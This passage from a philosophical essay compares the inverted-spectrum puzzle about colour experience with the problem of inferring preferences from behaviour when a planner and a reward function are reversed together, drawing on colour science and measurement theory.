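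The problem about preferences would then depend on the problem about colour, but more for some preferences than for others. If a tomato looks to Ben the way grass looks to Ann, both can still want tea, a pay rise or a ripe tomato, and the same evidence will show it. But suppose Ann and Ben each ask a decorator for a blue bedroom because they love the way blue looks. They use the same word and choose the same paint, yet they want different experiences. A description that didn't settle what blue was like for each of them would leave out part of what they wanted.

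For other cases, Chalmers suggests that if someone insists a being without experience cannot really believe anything, we can subtract the experience and call what remains a "pseudobelief". It would explain most of what a being does just as well as a belief would. We can do the same with desire. Dai's forward step gives his engineer a machine with pseudodesires, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to them without change. Whether to call them preferences may be partly a question about words, but it is also a moral question for anyone who thinks that only the wants of conscious beings matter morally.

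### Swapped colours and reversed wants

In 1690, the English philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Neither would ever find out, since both would have learned to call the violet "blue". This case, known as the inverted spectrum, closely resembles the reversed account of a person, in which she hates what she pursues and is bad at avoiding it.

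Colours are harder to swap than Locke supposed. The psychologist Stephen Palmer examined possible swaps in 1999, beginning with one that reverses the order of the colours in the rainbow. If Ben's experiences were reversed in this way, an orange would look to him roughly as the sky looks to Ann. Ann would say that the orange has some red and some yellow in it. Ben would see a colour with neither, so he would say something different.

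Swapping pairs of colours would also affect how people judge them. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a man who saw the two swapped would find lemons oddly dark. C. L. Hardin makes a similar point about brown. If we darken an orange patch, it turns brown, which looks to most people like a new colour, whereas a darkened blue patch still looks blue. If Ben's orange and blue were swapped, he would report a new colour when we darkened the blue patch rather than the orange one.

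Palmer thought that three colour swaps might go unnoticed, depending on how much weight we give to categories such as brown and pink. One swaps red with green, another swaps both blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all of these swaps at once. He concluded that we can learn from behaviour how a person's experiences are related to one another, but not which experiences they are. Kim draws a similar distinction.

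Because colour space is asymmetrical, a careful observer could detect a reversal of someone's colour experiences, but not a reversal in the account of a person's wants. Neither Palmer nor Armstrong and Mindermann compare the two cases, but doing so explains the difference. The story about Ben changes his experiences and leaves him able to judge them correctly, so the change shows in what he says. The story about wants reverses both the planner and the reward function, and the two reversals cancel exactly, so the person's behaviour stays the same.

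A sceptic about colour could use the same trick. Suppose Ben has swapped experiences and also misjudges them. A lemon looks dark to him, but he is convinced it looks light. An orange looks unmixed, but he is convinced he can see some red in it. Each mistake cancels one of the differences, so he says exactly what Ann does. No test of his behaviour will reveal the swap, however lopsided colour space is. To reject this story we must assume people are mostly right about how things look to them, just as we reject the reversed wants by assuming people mostly pursue what they want.

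The assumption about wants is plausibly part of what "want" means. A functionalist can say the same of the assumption about colour, because he thinks an experience of yellow is partly defined by the judgements it leads to. Porter and Chalmers cannot, because they think how a lemon looks to Ben is distinct from what he judges about it. On their view, it is at least conceivable that Ben's judgements never match how things look to him.

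| | Would behaviour reveal it? | Would a complete physical description reveal it? | Would it change how a friend should treat the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped colours, with different wiring in the brain | Probably, for most swaps | It would reveal the wiring | Very little |
| Swapped colours, with an identical brain | No | No | Very little |
| Reversed wants and a reversed planner | No | No | Completely |

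The second row describes something that physicalists think is impossible and that Chalmers thinks is conceivable but contrary to the laws of nature. If it did happen, two people would have different experiences, and the physical description would have left out a fact about each of them. The third row gives a second description of one person, and the best reply to it is that it misuses the word "want". So although no observation rules out either reversal, only the swapped colours would show that physics leaves out something real.

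A reader of *Consciousness* asked Porter about a colour swap that he would notice. If neuroscientists could make him see blue as he used to see red, or make the smell of roses or the note C appear to him as blue, just by adjusting his neurons, would he accept that neurons explain blueness? Palmer also thought the most promising experiments would alter one person's brain and ask her what had changed, because she could compare the new experience with her memory of the old. Such experiments could show which changes in the brain swap which colours for her, but they would still rely on her knowing what blue was like before the operation.

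### What matches and choices can measure

Colour measurement and utility measurement each have a uniqueness theorem, but the two theorems differ. In 1853, the German mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out laws for matching lights. If one light matches another, they still match after we add the same third light to both, or double the intensity of both. We can match any light by mixing three suitable primaries, though we sometimes have to add a primary to the light being matched instead of to the mixture.

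David Krantz restated these laws as axioms in 1975 and proved that we can assign three numbers to every light so that two lights match exactly when their numbers are equal, and the numbers for a mixture are the sums of the numbers for its parts. The assignment is unique up to an invertible linear transformation, which means we can replace the three numbers with any three weighted sums of them, as long as we can work back to the originals.

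The yellow light that matched a mixture of red and green is an example. The second column of the table gives the responses of the long-, medium- and short-wave cones, in that order. The first new number is the sum of the long- and medium-wave responses, the second is their difference, and the third is the short-wave response, unchanged.

| Light | Cone responses | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 0 |
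| Green | 4, 7, 0 | 11, −3, 0 |
| Red and green together | 10, 8, 0 | 18, 2, 0 |
| Yellow | 10, 8, 0 | 18, 2, 0 |

Both sets of numbers predict every match correctly, so we can't tell from the matches alone which set describes the cones. We have much less freedom with utility. We can only multiply a utility function by a positive number and add a constant, which leaves us two numbers to choose, whereas a linear transformation of three colour numbers leaves us nine. But the zero point of utility is arbitrary, while the zero point of colour is fixed because the absence of light must get 0, 0, 0.

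Krantz also co-wrote a multi-volume work on measurement theory that covers both utility and colour, but he does not discuss what the two theorems imply for Porter's arguments. The most important difference between the two cases is that preference has a direction and matching does not. If one light matches another, the second matches the first, so we can put a minus sign in front of any of the three colour numbers without affecting the predictions. A utility function can be multiplied only by a positive number, because a negative one would reverse the preferences. Someone who knows an agent's preferences therefore cannot confuse her utility function with its reverse.

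But an observer sees choices, and has to assume that they reveal preferences. If he doesn't know whether the agent takes the option with the highest number or the lowest, he can multiply the utility function by a negative number as well as a positive one, and the reversed function fits the choices equally well.

We can give the colour numbers a direction too, but only by asking people for more than matches. If they tell us which lights look neither reddish nor greenish, we can find an axis that runs from red to green. We still can't tell from their answers which end should get the positive numbers. To decide that, we have to ask which lights look *reddish* and trust that the word means to them what it means to us. A man whose experiences of red and green were swapped would give the same answers, provided he had learned the words in the usual way and the other asymmetries didn't reveal the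 swap.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared preferences with sensations. In their 1944 book, they wrote that every claim to measure something must ultimately rest on an immediate sensation, which we may be unable to analyse and don't need to. They gave light, heat and muscular effort as the sensations behind measurement in physics, and said that the sensation of preferring one thing to another plays this part for utility. They also likened the economics of their day to the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not say by how much.

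This need not mean that preference belongs with colour, because their theorem would give the same numbers for a ranking that nobody felt. The history of heat also suggests that measurement can start from a sensation and end up measuring something else. Physicists learned to measure temperature with thermometers, which agree with our feelings only roughly, and nobody now thinks that a cup of tea has to feel warm to someone to have a temperature. They could do this because heat has effects, such as making mercury expand, that they could study without mentioning how it feels. Preferences also have such effects, in what people choose. So do experiences of colour, in what people match, sort and say, but even with a theory of those effects, Porter would still ask about the sensation itself, as he did when his critics brought up heat.
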